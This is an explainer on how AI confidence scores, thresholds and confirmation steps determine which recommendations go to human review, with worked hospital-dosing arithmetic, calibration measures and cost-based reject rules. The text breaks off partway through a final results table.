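# How confidence thresholds and confirmation steps shape human oversight of AI recommendations

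## How a confidence score leads to a warning or a confirmation

Many AI systems attach a *confidence score* to each recommendation, a number or label that indicates how likely the recommendation is to be right. The score often determines how much human attention a case receives. Designers set a *confidence threshold*, the score at which the system changes what it does. A recommendation that scores above the threshold goes through, while one that scores below it carries a warning, waits for someone to confirm it, or goes to a different person. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) names fraud detection, medical image triage, content moderation and industrial inspection among the fields that suit this arrangement. People cannot check everything, so the threshold directs them to the cases where the system is most likely to be wrong. This works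 only if low scores mark the wrong recommendations and the person who sees the warning or confirmation request responds usefully.

### One recommendation, from model to doctor

Suppose a doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient with weak kidneys. The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so a standard dose could build up. The hospital's software suggests a lower dose of 500 mg every twelve hours, with a confidence of 0.72. Because this is below the hospital's threshold of 0.80, the software holds the order until the doctor confirms the dose. If the confidence had been 0.91, the order would have gone straight to the pharmacy. At 0.40, a cautious hospital might use *deferral*, which means sending the case to a person, such as a clinical pharmacist, instead of letting the system's recommendation stand.

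The simplest rule uses one confidence threshold. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) kept an AI's rating whenever its confidence exceeded the threshold and had people rate everything else. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* uses two thresholds, so the software accepts clear matches, rejects clear mismatches and leaves the uncertain cases in between to a person. Under either rule, *coverage* is the share of cases handled without extra human review.

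Drug tools already use such cut-offs. *Machine learning-driven decision support for antibiotic optimization in typhoid fever* describes a model that ranks antibiotics for each patient and labels its top choice "Confident" when the estimated chance of success is at least 0.5, and "Ambiguous" below that. The model labeled its top choice Confident for 242 patients and Ambiguous for 173. The developers chose 0.5 partly because it is the usual cut-off in two-way classification, a reason that has little to do with typhoid or the consequences of a failed antibiotic.

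### Where the number comes from

A classifier, a model that picks from a fixed list of answers, computes a probability for each answer, and the highest probability usually serves as the confidence score. Some designers also look at the gap between the top two probabilities, since 0.51 against 0.48 is close to a tie.

Language models write free text, so a confidence score has to be obtained separately. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 methods for estimating confidence in medical diagnosis. Ten of them combine the probabilities that the model computes for each token (a word or a fragment of one) it writes, for example by averaging them. Another 13 put the same question to the model several times and measure how far the answers agree. The remaining four ask the model about its own answer.

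Agreement between repeated answers is an intuitive signal of confidence in the dosing case. In *User Beware*, users asked six AI tools the same dosing questions about patients with kidney impairment three times. The daily dose varied between repeats by an average of 50% for the most consistent tool and 469% for the least consistent. A dose that varies that much warrants checking, but agreement is weaker evidence that a dose is correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

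Asking the model for a confidence score takes the least computation. In one template from *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model is shown its own answer and asked, "How confident are you that the proposed answer is correct?" It is told to reply with a number from 0 to 100. That number may carry almost no information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small language models asked in the simplest way report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Researchers have not settled which kind of score is best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the best-performing kind can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

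These choices determine how much work goes to people. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) set up the language model GPT-4o in eight reasonable ways to sort 1,200 questions from the UK Parliament into 21 policy topics, and sent any answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to human review. Depending on the set-up, this rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers. In the default set-up it flagged 36.0%, and the remaining answers were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all answers, so the flagged answers were more often wrong. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule flagged 0.9% and accuracy barely changed, from 68.5% to 68.7%, probably because the procedure could read the score before the model had reached its final answer. The experiment measured how many answers would go to review, but not how well people would review them, because no reviewers took part.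 Yorke also examined 37 UK and EU policy documents, including the EU AI Act with its article on human oversight, and found that they leave the choice of measures and thresholds largely to the organisations involved.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches observed accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the recommendations given at 80% confidence turn out to be right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence scores separate right recommendations from wrong ones, regardless of the scores' exact values. A system can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

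Two hypothetical dosing tools each make 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. Tool A gives every recommendation a confidence of 80%. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination between right and wrong doses, so any threshold will flag all 100 or none. Tool B gives 99% to the 80 right doses and 95% to the 20 wrong ones. It is very poorly calibrated, since none of the doses scored at 95% is right, but flagging every dose below 97% catches all the errors and nothing else. Tool B is far more useful for deciding which cases a person should see, provided someone has tested it and knows where to set the threshold. A hospital that trusted the 95% scores and set the threshold at 90% would flag nothing.

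The usual measure of discrimination, which Ren and colleagues also use, is AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Tool A's AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, and Tool B's is 1.

*RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a factory-inspection system similar to Tool B. It classifies surface defects and sends a case to human review when its confidence falls below 0.90. On 270 test images, it sent 237 (88%) to people, including both of the images it had misclassified. Of these, 223 had scores between 0.60 and 0.90, averaging about 0.80, and the classifier was right on every one. Both errors were among the 14 images below 0.60. A threshold of 0.60 would have caught the same errors with 14 reviews instead of 237, though two errors are far too few to justify choosing it. The developers had not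 searched for the best threshold.

Researchers sometimes confuse calibration with discrimination. *Sem-Detect* (2026) presents a detector of AI-written peer reviews and describes its scores as well calibrated because right answers average 0.91 and wrong ones 0.72. That gap is evidence that the scores discriminate between right and wrong answers, but calibration would require about 72% of the answers scored near 0.72 to be right. The gap is still useful because, with a threshold of 0.80, the detector handles 79% of the reviews automatically and gets 94.7% of those right.

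### What the person does with the case

*Overreliance* is accepting an AI recommendation that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting one that is right. Both are behaviours. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance from trust, which is a state of mind. For example, a doctor may distrust the software and still accept the dose it recommends because the ward is busy.

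The label "overreliant" can also cover different events. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that the older way of counting applies it both to a doctor who accepts a wrong dose from the software but would have chosen a wrong dose anyway, and to a doctor who abandons a right dose for the software's wrong one. The software made only the second doctor's decision worse. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to record what each person would have decided alone, and 20 of the 22 experiments in that review do so by asking for an initial decision before showing the AI's.

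The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations put before a person that the person stops. It doesn't count errors that the software never flags. Suppose the hospital's software makes 1,000 dose recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The threshold flags 100 doses, including 30 of the wrong ones. The doctors stop 18 of those 30, a catch rate of 60%, and also reject 7 of the 70 correct doses that were flagged. But because the other 20 wrong doses never triggered a prompt, the system as a whole stops only 18 of 50 errors, or 36%. Of the 32 errors it misses, 12 result from the doctors' review and 20 from the threshold.

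The catch rate may also fall below 60% because of *habituation*, the weakening of a person's response to a prompt they have seen many times. A doctor who reads the first prompt of the week carefully may confirm the fortieth without reading it, making errors that affect later patients more likely to be missed.

### How much the step demands

A *confirmation step* is any action a person must take before a recommendation takes effect. The options in the dosing example are listed below, roughly from least effort to most.

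| Step | What the doctor has to do |
|---|---|
| Notice | Nothing; a label beside the dose reads "low confidence" |
| Click | Press a button to confirm the dose |
| Typed reason | Write down why the dose suits this patient |
| Own answer first | Enter a dose before the software shows its own |
| Second person | Wait until a pharmacist has also approved the dose |
| Hard stop | Meet a further condition, such as a new kidney test, because no click will dismiss the warning |

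A notice is only a warning, since the order goes ahead even if the clinician does nothing. *Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization* proposes a signal of this kind, which tells clinicians when a suggestion needs further review before they apply it. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* goes further, proposing a workflow in which pharmacists accept, modify or dismiss each suggestion and attach a short reason code, such as "wrong grade" or "insufficient evidence". Picking a code from a list takes more effort than a click but less than typing a reason, and a hurried pharmacist could come to pick the same code every time.

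Asking for the person's own answer first is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step designed to make people reason before they accept a recommendation. The steps in the table are ordered by effort, not effectiveness. Meeting an easy condition at a hard stop may take less thought than writing an honest reason.

### What sets the prompt off

Designers have at least three reasons to interrupt someone, which discussions of "human in the loop" systems often fail to distinguish. The software may have low confidence in the recommendation. The action may carry high stakes, whatever the confidence. For example, the oncology proposal would always require a pharmacist's confirmation for severe toxicities and for drugs with a narrow margin between a working dose and a harmful one. Or the prompt may appear every time, regardless of confidence or stakes.

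A prescription pilot in Utah combines all of these approaches. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes an AI agent from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the system defers to a clinician when it is uncertain or detects something unusual. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation, and a licensed practitioner must authorise every request during the pilot's initial phase.

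Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The agreement rate also does not measure how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations, since 91% agreement could come from good recommendations, inattentive reviewers, or both. The disagreements do not show which recommendations were wrong either, because when physicians asked for more information instead of agreeing, a second physician usually thought the request unnecessary. The company plans to check only 10% of cases in the next phase.

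What triggers a prompt determines how often it is worth reading. In the invented hospital, 30 of the 100 low-confidence prompts concern a wrong dose. If the software asked for confirmation every time, only 50 of 1,000 prompts would, and a doctor who clicked "confirm" without looking would be right 95% of the time. A prompt triggered by high stakes is no more likely to concern an error than an every-time prompt unless the software errs more often on dangerous drugs, although each error it catches matters more. Asking every time does put all 50 wrong doses in front of a doctor, so even a catch rate of 40% would stop 20 of them, two more than the threshold did, but it would add 900 interruptions.

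Much of the evidence on people clicking through prompts comes from systems that show one every time, without using a confidence score. It shows how people respond when almost every prompt is a false alarm. A confidence threshold is meant to prevent this, but a poorly chosen one, such as the 0.90 in the factory system, recreates it.

A confirmation step is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping wrong recommendations outweighs the time it takes, the right recommendations people reject and the attention they lose for later prompts. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that the best threshold depends on the harm an error does, the cost of a review and the reviewer's own error rate, so this balance can differ within a single system. In the invented hospital, the confirmation step stops 18 wrong doses, but it interrupts the doctor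 100 times and leads the doctor to reject 7 right doses. These figures don't include any effect of the interruptions on the doctor's attention the following week.

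## The arithmetic of setting a threshold

The hypothetical hospital can use the cost of a wrong dose, the cost of a review and an estimated catch rate to work out which recommendations should trigger a prompt. The costs and catch rates in the worked examples below are illustrative.

### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the confidence score of a recommendation, and assume the scores are well calibrated, so the chance of an error is 1 − p. Let C be the cost of an error that goes through, r the cost of one review, and h the catch rate. C and r must be in the same unit, such as money or minutes of staff time.

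Without a review, the expected cost is (1 − p)C. With one, the hospital pays r, and the error still goes through whenever the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is r + (1 − p)(1 − h)C. The review is the cheaper option when

(1 − p)hC > r, which is the same as p < 1 − r/(hC).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the confidence threshold. Suppose a review costs 2 and an error costs 100. If the reviewer catches every error (h = 1), the threshold is 0.98. It falls to 0.967 at a catch rate of 0.6 and to 0.857 at 0.14. An antibiotic dose recommended with a confidence of 0.91 is therefore worth a prompt at the two higher catch rates but not at the lowest.

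A worse reviewer should get fewer prompts because each review costs the same but prevents less harm. At a catch rate of 0.02, reviewing a recommendation that is certain to be wrong has an expected saving of only 2, so no review saves more than it costs. But the rule compares only two options, reviewing a recommendation and letting it through. If the catch rate is very low, the hospital may do better to redesign the review or stop using the software for its riskiest cases.

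The formula also works in reverse. Given an existing threshold, it yields the implied harm of an error relative to the burden of a review. The invented hospital prompts for a review when confidence is below 0.80. With a catch rate of 0.6, that threshold is right only if a wrong dose is about eight times as bad as a review. That ratio seems far too low for a drug that can build up in a patient with weak kidneys.

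### Chow's rule

At h = 1, this is the rule that C. Chow derived in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that can reject a case instead of answering it. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the best policy is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely answer is at or below 1 − c, as stated in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). In the hospital, c is 2/100, which gives the 0.98 above. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2, for a threshold of 0.8, and notes that the action depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same action.

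Chow's rule has no separate term for the reviewer's catch rate, so the cost of a rejection, c, has to cover everything that follows it, including the reviewer's mistakes. A designer who counts only the reviewer's time in c implicitly assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes.

Review costs can differ from case to case. If a review costs 10 at night instead of 2, the threshold at a catch rate of 0.6 drops from 0.967 to 0.833. Errors also differ in severity. To allow for this, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give a rule under which the system rejects a case when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the cost of rejecting. Suppose the reviewer is perfect and two doses both have a confidence of 0.97, so any single confidence threshold would treat them the same way. If the remaining 3% is the chance of an overdose that costs 500,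 the expected loss is 15 and a review at 2 is worthwhile. If it is the chance of a slight underdose that costs 20, the expected loss is only 0.6 and the dose should go through without review.

The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. They proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. When the threshold is high, even slight miscalibration matters. If the software gives a probability of 0.99 for doses that are right only 95% of the time, the hospital accepts an expected loss of 5 per dose to avoid a review that costs 2.

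Some cases need review for a reason that p may not reflect. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguous cases, where the model can't reliably distinguish between the possible answers, from novel cases, which are very different from the training data. A child would be a novel case for dosing software trained only on adults. One remedy the paper describes is a separate filter that checks how closely a case resembles the training data before the model makes a prediction.

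### The cost of rejecting right recommendations

So far the reviewer's only mistake has been to miss errors. Reviewers also reject right recommendations. Let f be the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects and D the cost of each such rejection. A review now pays when (1 − p)hC exceeds r + pfD, and the threshold becomes

(hC − r)/(hC + fD).

In the invented hospital, doctors have a catch rate of 0.6 and reject 7 of the 70 right doses they review, so f is 0.1. If wrongly rejecting a dose causes only a short delay, D is 10 and the threshold falls from 0.967 to 0.951. If the doctor replaces the right dose with a harmful one, D could be 100, which would lower the threshold to 0.829.

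On these figures, the hospital's confirmation step has a net benefit of between 900 and 1,530, before counting any effect on the doctor's attention to later prompts. Stopping 18 errors saves 1,800. From that we subtract 200 for the 100 reviews and between 70 and 700, depending on D, for the 7 wrongful rejections.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, address the same problem for tasks such as fraud detection, where the costly cases are rare. They assume that the human expert makes mistakes at some rate. The expected cost of deferring a case is therefore the cost of the review plus that error rate times the cost of the mistake, which may be a missed fraud or a false alarm against an honest customer.

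### The trade-off between coverage and errors

A threshold also determines coverage and the error rate among cases that pass without review (selective risk). Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers this error rate if the confidence scores distinguish well between correct and incorrect recommendations, because the recommendations most likely to be wrong go to review first. Plotting the error rate against coverage for every possible threshold gives the *risk–coverage curve*.

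Suppose the hospital's software makes 1,000 calibrated recommendations, 700 at a confidence of 0.98, 200 at 0.85 and 100 at 0.60. The expected number of errors is 14 in the first group, 30 in the second and 40 in the third, or 84 in all.

| Threshold | Prompts | Errors among the prompts | Share of prompts that hold an error | Coverage | Error rate among passed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 0 | 0 | – | 100% | 8.4% |
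| 0.70 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 90% | 4.9% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 70 | 23% | 70% | 2.0% |
| Prompt every time | 1,000 | 84 | 8.4% | 0% | – |

As reviewers check more prompts, they find fewer errors per additional prompt. The first 100 prompts average 0.40 errors each, the next 200 average 0.15 and the last 700 average 0.02. Chow proved a general version of this, which *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates. On a curve of errors against rejections, the slope at any point equals the rejection threshold, so the earliest rejections remove the most error. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* also found diminishing returns from extra review, in simulations with 10,000 cases each.

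Singh and colleagues turn this into a break-even price for a review, which is the cost of the errors that deferral avoids divided by the number of cases deferred. Their derivation assumes that the expert makes no mistakes. On that assumption, the first 100 prompts avoid errors that would cost 4,000, so they are worthwhile if each review costs less than 40. The next 200 are worthwhile only if a review costs less than 15, and the last 700 only if it costs less than 2.

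Measured curves have the same shape. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) reports one for a model that chooses among listed options and gives each a probability. The model comes from the researchers' own company, Fastino Labs, and the scores come from a sample of questions run by an outside leaderboard. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate among passed cases | Share of deferred cases that hold an error |
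|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 18.5% | – |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 13.8% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 76.1% | 8.0% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 67.9% | 5.0% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 56.0% | 2.6% | 39% |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 roughly halves the error rate among passed answers, but it sends about 12 more answers in every 100 to a person, and only about one in six of those is wrong. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 1.8% on language tasks and 7.5% on knowledge questions, so the same threshold could result in quite different error rates among passed answers in different subjects.

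An organisation that cannot put a number on the harm of an error can still choose a point on the curve. It might set a maximum error rate among passed cases and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise the error rate. Franc and colleagues proved that both goals lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's costs. The system passes cases whose expected loss is below a cut-off, rejects those above it and, where necessary, chooses at random among cases exactly at the cut-off. If the hospital's staff could manage only 200 reviews, they would review all 100 recommendations at 0.60 and a random half of those at 0.85, and would see 55 of the 84 expected errors.

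This method requires less of the confidence score than the cost formula does. The score only has to separate correct recommendations from incorrect ones well, because the hospital can find its threshold by measuring the error rate at each candidate setting. Statistical guarantees for a threshold chosen this way require a further test on new cases.

### When more prompts stop fewer errors

The 0.90 threshold shows a doctor 70 of the 84 errors, and the 0.70 threshold shows only 40. If the catch rate is 0.6 at both thresholds, the doctor stops 42 errors at 0.90 and 24 at 0.70. Counting the errors that never triggered a prompt, 42 remain at 0.90 and 60 at 0.70, so the 0.90 threshold is better.

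But the wider setting triples the number of prompts. If the doctor then reads each one less carefully and the catch rate drops to 0.3, the doctor stops 21 errors and 63 remain, compared with 60 under the narrower setting. Among the 200 extra prompts, the doctor catches 9 errors that would otherwise have gone through unseen, but catches only 12 among the original 100, down from 24.

The two settings leave equal numbers of errors when the doctor catches 24 of the 70, a catch rate of about 34%. Prompts also take time, so the break-even catch rate for total cost is higher, at 40% with the costs used above. The table shows how many of the 84 errors remain at different catch rates.

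| Catch rate | 100 prompts | 300 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60 | 42 | 34 |
| 0.30 | 72 | 63 | 59 |
| 0.15 | 78 | 74 | 71 |

Along any one row, more prompts leave fewer errors. The trouble comes when adding prompts also moves the hospital down a row.

This is plausible because the share of prompts that hold an error falls as the threshold rises, from 40% at the narrow setting to 23% at the wide one, and to 8.4% if the software prompts every time. A doctor who confirms everything unread would be right more often at each step, and so would have less reason to read. The arithmetic shows the direction of this incentive but not its strength. The best evidence for its strength is measured habituation to hospital alerts and browser warnings.

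The cost rule misses this effect because it treats each review separately, ignoring how each extra prompt makes the doctor less likely to catch errors in the others. At a catch rate of 0.3, it gives a threshold of 0.933, so the recommendations at 0.85 still appear to need prompts. But removing those prompts would restore the catch rate to 0.6 and cut the total cost from 6,900 to 6,200. In this example, because of the 200 extra prompts, the doctor misses 12 errors that would have been caught under the narrower setting, a loss of 1,200, or 6 per prompt. Adding that to the 2 for the doctor's time makes the real cost of a review 8 and lowers the threshold to 0.733. The recommendations at 0.85 then correctly go through without a prompt.

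### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold uses only p, the software's chance of being right. *Learning to defer* methods also estimate m, the person's chance of being right on each case. If the person decides the case in place of the software, deferral is worthwhile when (m − p)C exceeds r. With a review cost of 2 and an error cost of 100, the person has to be more than two percentage points more likely than the software to be right.

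Two doses with the same confidence can then need different handling. Suppose the software gives 0.85 to both a common antibiotic and a rare drug, and the pharmacist would get the antibiotic dose right 95% of the time and the rare drug dose right 70% of the time. A threshold of 0.90 sends both to the pharmacist, while a learning-to-defer system sends only the antibiotic. That system would also leave a dose at 0.60 to the software if the pharmacist had only a 50% chance of getting it right, although a hospital might reasonably want a specialist to review that dose instead.

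Singh and colleagues describe these methods as training the predictor and the deferral rule together, with the expert's accuracy and the cost of review included in the training objective. The predictor can then specialize in the cases that people find hard. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* traces one influential version to Mozannar and Sontag, and describes later work that chooses the most suitable of several experts. It also cites a proof that finding the best combination of classifier and deferral rule is computationally intractable in general, even for simple linear models, so practical systems may have to use approximations.

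Learning to defer needs records of people's decisions on similar cases, but those records may not reflect how people perform when the system is in use. A pharmacist who works out a dose alone may perform differently from one who sees the software's dose and has to confirm it, because the second pharmacist can simply agree. Accuracy recorded during a quiet trial may also overstate accuracy on a busy ward.

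### Evaluating the reviewer as part of the system

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, evaluate the software and the human review together. Their framework, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), comes from the company Scale AI and applies to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. It looks for the cheapest review policy that reaches a required level of reliability. For a confidence threshold,

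reliability = coverage × accuracy of passed cases + share reviewed × success rate of review.

With the hospital's threshold at 0.70 and a catch rate of 0.6, 856 of the 900 passed doses are right. Of the 100 reviewed doses, 60 were right from the start, and the doctor corrects 24 of the other 40. Assuming the doctor rejects no correct doses, the success rate of review is 84%, and reliability across all 1,000 doses is 94%.

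This success rate differs from the catch rate because it also counts right recommendations that the reviewer leaves alone. At the 0.90 threshold, the same catch rate of 0.6 produces a higher success rate, about 91%, only because more of the reviewed doses were right to begin with. A doctor who approved every dose would score 60% at the narrow setting and 77% at the wide one.

Chatrath and colleagues tested the framework on 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence score, and the researchers treated any verdict scoring below the threshold as referred to a clinician. They used half of the cases to choose each threshold and the other half to test it. For a system to qualify, there had to be 95% statistical confidence that at least 76%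 of the final verdicts would be right.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet the researchers' standard, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review of only 29.6%. The likely reason is that Sonnet 5's confidence scores better separated correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.681 against 0.601 for GPT-5.4. Comparing systems at one target can still be misleading, because some use only a few distinct confidence scores and so offer few possible thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and no threshold short of reviewing every case met the standard.

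No clinicians took part in this test. The researchers assumed review would succeed 90% of the time, which also meant no policy could exceed 90% reliability. To show how much the results depended on this assumption, they calculated the lowest success rate at which each system would still qualify. That rate was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 but 89.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna, which left Luna almost no margin.

The Sonnet 5 figures allow a rough estimate of how many wrong verdicts clinicians would need to correct. If the system was about equally accurate on both halves of the cases, a little under half of the verdicts it sent to review were right. If clinicians never overturned a right verdict, they would need to correct about 40% of the wrong ones for the system to qualify, and about 80% to reach the assumed success rate. Whether clinicians can do either has to be measured, and the framework can include those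 results once someone collects them.

Other models also take the reviewer's performance as an input. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* assumes a perfect reviewer, so in its model extra review can waste time but never increase errors. Singh and colleagues allow for reviewer mistakes but use a fixed error rate. Chatrath and colleagues warn that reviewers' success rate may vary with the policy, since a stricter threshold can send them a harder set of cases, but their main results hold the rate at 90%.

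The real catch rate, and how it changes with the number of prompts, has to be measured rather than derived from theory. This requires an independent check of approved cases, or test cases with known answers, as in some studies of approval prompts in AI coding tools. Ordinary usage records, such as the agreement rate from the Utah pilot, are rarely enough. Choosing between two thresholds also takes more than one measurement. If the hospital found a catch rate of 60% at 100 prompts, it still wouldn't know whether the rate would stay above 34% at 300.

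## Tests of whether AI confidence can support a threshold

The cost rule works only if the scores are well calibrated, and any threshold works only if the scores discriminate between right and wrong recommendations. An organisation can test both conditions before it relies on a threshold. It collects cases with known answers, measures calibration and discrimination, rescales the scores if necessary, chooses a threshold, and works out an upper limit on the error rate among the cases that pass. It repeats the tests after any change of model, task or population.

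### Cases with known answers

The test cases have to resemble the ones the software will handle. The invented hospital could take 400 recent antibiotic orders from its own wards and have pharmacists work out the correct dose for each without seeing the software's suggestion. Textbook problems or orders from a children's hospital would be poor substitutes.

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) followed these steps with eleven open models small enough to run on a laptop. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from two tests and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. ARC-Challenge contains grade-school science questions, while TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. For each test, Shen used 200 questions to rescale the scores and set the threshold, and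 used the rest (1,271 for ARC-Challenge and 617 for TruthfulQA) to check the result.

The answer key needs checking too. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen loaded, the right answer always came first, so a program that always picked the first option would have scored 100% before Shen shuffled the options and 24.8% afterward.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate it, a tester sorts cases into bands by confidence, often ten, and finds the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each band.

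Suppose the hospital tests 100 doses. In one band, 60 doses have an average confidence of 0.95 and 51 are right (85%), a gap of 10 percentage points. In the other, 40 doses have an average confidence of 0.70 and 26 are right (65%), a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points, or 0.08. This figure depends partly on where the tester draws the bands, and it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

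A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this separation, called discrimination, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the science questions, Gemma3-12B got 89.2% right with an ECE of 0.068, but its AUROC was only 0.509. If the hospital's software performed like this, about 108 of 1,000 doses would be wrong. Sending the 100 lowest-scoring doses to a doctor would catch about 11 of the errors, roughly as many as sending 100 doses at random.

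Badly calibrated scores can still rank cases usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed those that someone had already solved or that had no clear true-or-false answer. The model's average stated probability for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%).

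Its AUROC, however, was 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given a probability of 0.75 or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use these scores to decide which problem to try first, but not to predict success. The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes.

### What rescaling can and cannot fix

Rescaling replaces each raw score with a new one, using a curve that the tester fits to labelled cases. *Temperature scaling* takes the logarithm of the score's odds, divides it by a single number called the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability. For example, a confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. At a temperature of 2, the new odds are the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, so the new confidence is 0.75.

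*Platt scaling* also multiplies the odds by a constant. If the constant is one third, odds of 3 to 1 become even and the confidence drops from 0.75 to 0.50. This extra step matters for a model that always states more than 50% confidence but is right less than half the time. Temperature scaling can't calibrate such a model because it never moves a score from above 0.50 to 0.50 or below, however high the temperature.

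Shen proved this limit, and it affected eight of the 22 combinations of model and test. Gemma3-1B, for example, got 25.5% of the science questions right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

Neither method changes the order of the scores. With the Platt curve above, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.50 and one of 0.80 becomes 0.40, so a threshold of 0.40 on the new scale flags the same doses as a threshold of 0.80 on the old one. The AUROC and the trade-off between coverage and errors also stay the same. Gemma3-1B's AUROC, for example, was 0.516 both before and after Platt scaling. After rescaling, the hospital can read a score as a probability and put it into the cost rule, but it can't catch more errors with the same number of prompts.

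A third method, *isotonic regression*, fits a step function instead of a smooth curve, so it can give different raw scores the same new value. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of about 20 distinct scores to about five, and in the worst cases to one. With only one score, a threshold can only pass everything or send everything to review.

### Limiting the error rate among passed cases

A threshold may let through few errors in a test by luck. Suppose the hospital fixes its threshold in advance and checks n doses that pass. If the true error rate were 5% or higher, the chance of finding no errors would be at most 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59, where it is 4.8%. So if the hospital checks 59 passed doses and finds no errors, it can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. To claim with the same confidence that the rate is below 10%, it needs only 29 doses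 with no errors.

This is the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound. It also works when there are some errors, but it then requires more cases.

| Errors found | Passed cases needed to claim less than 5% | Passed cases needed to claim less than 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29 |
| 1 | 93 | 46 |
| 2 | 124 | 61 |
| 4 | 181 | 89 |

Only orders that pass the threshold count, so at 70% coverage the hospital would have to label about 84 orders to get 59. It also has to decide in advance how many to check, because a hospital that keeps checking until it gets 59 error-free doses in a row will eventually succeed even with poor software.

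Trying many thresholds creates a similar problem. A threshold that is too lax has up to a 5% chance of passing its test. If the hospital tested 20 such thresholds independently, the chance of at least one passing would be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Tests on the same doses are not independent, so the real chance is usually lower but hard to calculate.

Shen's procedure deals with this by dividing the 5% among the candidates, so each of 20 thresholds gets 0.25%. The total risk then stays within 5%, however much the tests overlap. The correction raises the number of error-free cases needed from 59 to 117 for the 5% limit, and from 29 to 57 for the 10% limit. The hospital could instead choose a threshold on one set of cases and calculate the bound on a fresh set, where it has only one threshold to test.

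### How many small models qualified

Shen first set the limit at 20%, which would be far too lenient for drug doses. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had a qualifying threshold.

| Model | Test | Coverage | Error rate among passed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
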